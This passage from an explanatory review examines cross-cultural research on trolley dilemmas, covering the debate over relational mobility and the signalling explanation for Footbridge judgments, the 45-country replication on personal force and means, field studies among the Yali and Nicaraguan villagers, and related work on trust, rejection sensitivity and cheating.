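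Relational mobility may still affect judgments in Switch and Loop, even though the link disappeared there. Thomson's team found that relational mobility was lower where people had historically grown rice or faced more disease and natural disasters, and those conditions vary by region. If rice farming made relationships more fixed, and fixed relationships made people more cautious about sacrifice, both traits would also vary by region, and a model that controls for region could remove a real effect. But the same correction did not remove the link in Footbridge, so it can't have hidden every effect.

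It is also hard to know how certain the contrast between the dilemmas is. The country term in the simplified equation shifts answers to all three dilemmas together, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge varies from country to country. Without a further term for that variation, a model counts thousands of answers from one country as thousands of separate tests of how relational mobility affects the gap, and the contrast looks more certain than it is.

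### The reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to Claessens et al*, accepted that the new result was plausible and noted that relational mobility had become a stronger predictor in Footbridge. They explained the pattern by suggesting that if only the Footbridge sacrifice damages a reputation, the signalling explanation should apply only to Footbridge. Every experiment they knew of that had found that sacrifice makes a bad impression used Footbridge, a comparable case such as killing a crying baby to hide from soldiers, or a set of dilemmas that included at least one of these. The two studies they knew of that used only Switch found no bad impression.

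Both Switch studies were in the 2016 paper by Everett and colleagues, which the January article had cited for the general claim that endorsing sacrifice makes people look untrustworthy. Everett's team had predicted the weaker effect because using somebody as a means suggests a lack of respect for persons, which is less obvious in Switch. The original article could therefore have predicted a link in Footbridge alone. It found one in all three dilemmas, with the highest correlation in Switch, although the three intervals overlap too much for that ranking to be meaningful. The letter's result fits the theory better than the original result, which the theory was meant to explain.

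Loop fits the explanation less neatly. The trapdoor sacrifice made a somewhat bad impression, and it resembles Loop in that the death is a means and nobody uses personal force, so one would expect the link in Loop to be weak, falling between those in Switch and Footbridge. Awad and colleagues knew of no study that had measured what people infer from an answer to Loop. Perhaps observers don't hold the death against the person who flips the switch, because many of them find it hard to say whether it is intended. The reply also warned against relying on the two Switch studies, because all their participants were North American and people in Asia might think worse of somebody who would divert the trolley.

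Awad's team described the two analyses as far apart in the range of analyses that researchers could reasonably run, which is a fair description of both. The letter changed several things at once, so comparing the two results can't show which change removed the link in Switch and Loop. Researchers could find out by testing each change separately, since the data are public. For now, the Footbridge link is better supported because it appeared in two very different analyses. The links in Switch and Loop depend on how the analysis is done, and a simple correlation across 23 related countries is not a good reason to believe in them.

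Awad and colleagues ended their reply with the puzzle of what else could explain the wide variation between countries in endorsement of Switch and Loop, if relational mobility doesn't. They argued that on their original findings, Ockham's razor (the principle of preferring the simpler explanation) would have counted against any such hidden variable, because relational mobility seemed to explain the variation in all three dilemmas. But simplicity is a reason to choose between explanations only when they fit the data about equally well, and the letter had cast doubt on whether these did. The missing factor also need not be a single trait. Countries with a shared history share such things as legal traditions, religious teaching and beliefs about fate, and several of these could affect whether people think a bystander should touch the switch.

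## Later tests of the findings, 2021 to 2026

Researchers have since tested parts of this account separately, usually with different dilemmas and people. The best evidence concerns personal force and the use of somebody's death as a means, the two features that separate Switch from Footbridge.

### Force and means in 45 countries

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated Greene's experiments through 140 laboratories in 45 countries. They registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance so that they could not choose either to suit the results. The 27,502 people who finished the survey each read one trolley dilemma, then a version of it with a speedboat and people drowning in the sea. They rated the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). Nobody judged both Switch and Footbridge,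 so judging one could not influence how they judged the other, as it might have on the Moral Machine.

The first experiment compared Greene's pole and trapdoor cases, which differ in personal force. A separate comparison of the trapdoor case with the standard Switch dilemma measured the effect of using the death as a means without personal force. The second experiment tested whether the two features together lower ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects, as Greene had found in the United States.

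The researchers sorted the countries into three clusters from the 2018 Moral Machine study of self-driving cars. The table shows by how many points each feature lowered the average rating in the trolley dilemmas.

| Cluster | Personal force | Death as a means | Extra drop when both are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.59 | 1.46 | 1.23 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Eastern | 0.85 | 0.99 | −0.11 |

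Bago's team counted a result as strong evidence if its Bayes factor was above 10, meaning that the data were over ten times as probable if the effect existed as if it did not. Personal force and means each met this threshold in all three clusters, but the extra drop met it only in the Western cluster. Its Bayes factor was 9.4 in the Southern cluster and 0.6 in the Eastern one, which is too close to 1 to favour either possibility.

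The order of the three dilemmas doesn't depend on that extra drop. If people in Eastern countries object to force and to using somebody as a means, and add the two objections together, they will still prefer Switch to Loop and Loop to Footbridge. The second experiment used all three dilemmas, so its data could show whether the order holds when each person judges only one. The registered analyses were about force and means rather than this order.

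### Why four in five participants were left out

The main analyses exclude 81% of the participants. In the full sample, 53% said they already knew dilemmas of this kind, and the researchers had planned to exclude them because earlier exposure might have changed their answers. Others failed a question about the story, found the material confusing, had technical problems or were not native speakers of the survey's language. Had the researchers kept people who knew such dilemmas, they would have excluded only 36%.

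These rules left the second experiment with 323 people in the Eastern cluster and 690 in the Southern one, although Bago and colleagues had estimated that they needed 1,800 in each. The rules may also have distorted the sample, because they were more likely to exclude people who had encountered the trolley problem at university or who found the text hard to follow.

The researchers also reported results that included people who already knew such dilemmas. The effect of personal force hardly changed, going from 0.29 to 0.30 standard deviations in the Western cluster, from 0.51 to 0.44 in the Southern and from 0.38 to 0.36 in the Eastern. The effect of means also changed little. This is useful evidence about the Moral Machine, because many of its visitors had probably heard of the trolley problem. Familiarity doesn't seem to create the objections that would produce the shared order.

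The extra drop was less stable. In the Eastern cluster, it went from −0.11 to 0.85 points when the researchers included people who knew such dilemmas, and the evidence for it became strong when they excluded nobody. The original result could therefore be due to having too few participants. But the speedboat version showed no clear extra drop in the Eastern cluster under any of the exclusion rules, so the interaction may still be weaker there.

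Bago's team had also expected force and means to matter more in collectivistic countries, where they thought people might feel guilt and shame more strongly. They found no strong association, but most of the Bayes factors were close to 1, so the data also offer little evidence against an association. In a further analysis, they found no evidence that people in collectivistic countries accept the sacrifice less often overall. That fits the 2020 study, in which individualism did not account for the link with relational mobility. Bago's team did not test relational mobility itself.

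They concluded that the effect of personal force is probably universal, but added that it is "only universal to the cultures we tested". Their participants were mostly young and educated and had internet access, much like the visitors to the Moral Machine. Their claim is also about three clusters of countries, each of which could contain countries that don't show the effect. The 2020 study is stronger on this point because it found the same order in each of its 42 countries. Neither project included people who live in small communities and grow or hunt most of their own food.

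### Two villages with opposite answers

Piotr Sorokowski, Michał Białek and colleagues gave a version of the dilemma to the Yali, small-scale farmers in Papua, Indonesia. The Yali rarely chose to sacrifice one man to save five. Winking and Koster write in *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021) that no earlier study had reported such a low rate.

The Yali may have been more concerned about revenge than about a rule against killing. In PsyPost's *Yali horticulturalists in Papua are less willing to sacrifice one person* (2021), Białek explained that participants feared the dead man's relatives might attack the person responsible, his family or even the whole village. Refusing could therefore be "a cold calculation" of costs and benefits, since a killing that starts a feud might not even save lives. Psychologists usually read a refusal as a sign that somebody puts rules above consequences, but the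 Yali show that this reading can be wrong.

The result doesn't contradict the shared order, because it concerns how often people endorse a sacrifice, not how they rank the dilemmas. Evidence from Nicaragua is more of a problem for that order. Winking and Koster worked in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people who grow most of their own food. In their first study, 95 villagers said what they would do. In the second, 120 villagers rated another man's decision to make the sacrifice, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Besides the trolley stories, the researchers used versions about a cattle stampede, in which a man could close a gate to divert the herd or push somebody into its path.

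| Question | Diverting | Pushing | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would act, trolley | 93.5% | 78.1% | 0.15 |
| Would act, stampede | 93.9% | 62.1% | 0.003 |
| Average rating, trolley | 3.70 | 3.64 | 0.72 |
| Average rating, stampede | 3.68 | 3.44 | 0.19 |

The villagers favoured diverting over pushing in all four comparisons, but the difference was clear in only one. Small samples could explain the result in the first row, where only 32 people answered each trolley question. They are a poorer explanation for the third row, where about 60 people rated each story and the 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. In Bago's Western and Southern clusters, using the death as a means lowered ratings by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations even without pushing. The villagers probably see less difference between Switch and Footbridge than most people in the 45 countries do.

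However, their answers were not very consistent. Among people who took part in two rounds of the first study, the share who refused to act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%. Winking and Koster acknowledged that this cast doubt on the measure. The procedure also differed, since an interviewer read the stories aloud and answered questions about them, whereas participants in the 2020 study clicked on pictures.

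Even allowing for that, the villagers accepted sacrifice remarkably often. Their percentages for diverting were higher than those in any of the 42 countries. Their percentages for pushing were too, except that the 62% who accepted it in the stampede dilemma fell below Vietnam's 66%. In most of the comments they volunteered in the second study, the villagers weighed one death against five, and in very few did they appeal to a rule. Some considered consequences that trolley researchers seldom think about, such as the burials ("it's a lot of work to bury all of them", one villager observed) and the many children who would be left without fathers.

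A third study, by Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser in a Maya community in Mexico, found the usual objection to pushing someone to his death. Winking and Koster report that neither the Maya participants nor the Nicaraguan villagers judged harmful actions more severely than harmful failures to act. So the preference for diverting over pushing appears in at least one small-scale society but may be weak in another. Winking and Koster did not test Loop, so their study can't confirm or refute the full order.

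The results from these villages are also hard to explain by relational mobility. In a small community of relatives and neighbours, people presumably have few chances to replace the friends they lose. The signalling explanation would then predict that both the Yali and the Nicaraguan villagers would be reluctant to endorse a sacrifice, but the Nicaraguans endorsed it more than almost anyone else. Neither study measured relational mobility, so this is only indirect evidence. Close ties could also plausibly make people more willing to endorse a sacrifice. Winking and Koster cite experiments in which people were more willing to sacrifice one person for five when they imagined everyone involved belonged to their own family or group.

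### Whether sacrifice looks bad outside the West

Awad and colleagues had noted that the evidence of a bad impression came only from Western societies. *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021), which Awad co-authored, extended the evidence to 22 countries.

In November and December 2020, 23,929 participants, who broadly matched their countries' populations in age and gender, read a political leader's argument about a real dispute from the COVID-19 pandemic. Three of the disputes involved harming some people to benefit others: giving scarce ventilators to younger patients first, relaxing a lockdown at the risk of more deaths, and forcing everyone to carry a tracing device. Leaders who argued for these measures averaged 3.35 on a seven-point scale of trust, compared with 4.95 for leaders who argued against them.

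In a second task, participants voted for one of two leaders to control a donation to the children's charity UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money. Only 28% chose the leader who had endorsed the harm. Both analyses controlled for participants' own opinions on the policies, so the preference for like-minded people that Bostyn and colleagues described doesn't seem to explain the distrust.

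The other two disputes were about whether to share medicine and protective equipment with the rest of the world or keep them for the leader's own country. Here participants rated the leaders who wanted to share as more trustworthy. Everett and Colombatto's team predicted this reversal and found the predicted overall pattern in every country. The pattern was weakest in Israel, South Korea and China when participants rated the leaders, and in China, Israel and Canada when they voted.

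Each country's figure combines two effects, distrust of leaders who accept harm and trust in leaders who want to share, so a low figure like South Korea's or China's could come from either. These low figures would count against the signalling explanation if they meant that people there hardly mind when somebody endorses a sacrifice, because people would then have less reason to avoid endorsing one. But they could instead come from the answers about sharing, as the researchers suggest Israel's did. The pattern also does not follow relational mobility closely. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were among the countries with larger effects, although relational mobility is generally low in the Middle East.

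The study supports the idea that people in many cultures think less of someone who endorses a sacrifice. It is weaker evidence about societies with the least relational mobility, because it did not include Japan, Hungary, Hong Kong or Taiwan. It also asked about politicians, whom people do not choose or lose as they do friends, and these politicians proposed policies rather than pushing anyone. One of the three harmful policies threatened people's privacy rather than their lives.

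*The Search for Predictable Moral Partners* (Turpin, Walker and colleagues, 2020) used dilemmas closer to the original ones. Across four studies, participants judged people who would sacrifice one person for the greater good to be less moral and less predictable than people who would let five die. Predictability might matter more to someone who can't easily find a new friend. The participants included 81 people from traditional communities in Papua, but the other 1,457 lived in the United States.

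### Fear of rejection

The first step of the explanation, that alienating people has worse consequences where relational mobility is low, has held up fairly well. *A Socio-Ecological Approach to Cross-Cultural Differences in the Sensitivity to Social Rejection* had already found that relational mobility could statistically explain part of the difference between cultures in how alert people are to possible rejection. Huang, de Almeida and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Low relational mobility fosters interpersonal indecision through increased sensitivity to social rejection*, which reported four studies with 2,874 people in three countries.

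Participants in countries with low relational mobility reported more difficulty with decisions that affected their relationships. Relational mobility and worry about rejection could statistically account for the differences between countries. In the third study, the researchers traced the difficulty to concern about bad outcomes for relationships, and in the fourth they found the same pattern with a general measure of indecision. With only three countries, other differences between them could produce much the same result.

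The findings also suggest a different explanation for the trolley results. On the Moral Machine, people refused the sacrifice by doing nothing. If low relational mobility makes people avoid difficult decisions, more of them might do nothing, whether or not they worried about looking untrustworthy. But Huang's team studied decisions about relationships, and the people on the tracks are strangers. A general reluctance to act should also lower endorsement of the sacrifice in all three dilemmas, whereas the 2020 reanalysis found a link with relational mobility only in Footbridge.

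In a smaller study, Oda (2025) tested whether people who see their own surroundings as less mobile judge unusual behaviour more harshly. Two groups of 320 Japanese participants evaluated somebody who gave away all of a sum of money and somebody who shared it equally. Participants liked the equal sharer more, but how mobile they thought their society was made little difference to how much they liked either person. This is at most weak evidence against the signalling explanation, because giving away money is very different from killing. Oda also notes that perceptions of relational mobility vary less in Japan than in the United States, which makes any effect harder to detect.

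### Relational mobility and cheating

Scott Claessens and Thanos Kyritsis, two of the three researchers behind the 2020 letter, applied a similar method to other kinds of moral behaviour in *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries*. They linked relational mobility scores to two surveys, one of 27,125 people in 27 countries and the other of 54,728 people in 32. They controlled for the harsh environments and types of farming that may have shaped relational mobility.

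The second survey asked whether four offences could ever be justified: claiming government benefits without being entitled to them, avoiding a fare on public transport, cheating on taxes and accepting a bribe. Relational mobility did not clearly predict answers about any of the four, but the estimates were imprecise. For avoiding a fare, the 95% interval ran from −2.06 to 0.24 in log-odds, so the data do not rule out an appreciable link.

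This does not directly refute the claim about trolley dilemmas, because people commit the four offences for their own gain, while someone who pushes the man off the footbridge gains nothing. Claessens and Kyritsis were also testing the rival idea that competition to be chosen makes people more cooperative. If such competition has little effect on moral attitudes, that weakens one objection to the signalling explanation.

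The result does count against a broader version of the signalling idea. People who excuse bribery or tax fraud also look untrustworthy, so if low relational mobility made people generally careful about expressing moral opinions, they should condemn these offences more strongly. The survey should have been well suited to detecting this, because most participants answered face to face with an interviewer. Any effect of relational mobility on trolley judgments may therefore be specific to cases like Footbridge, where a well-meant act can make a person seem dangerous to associate with.
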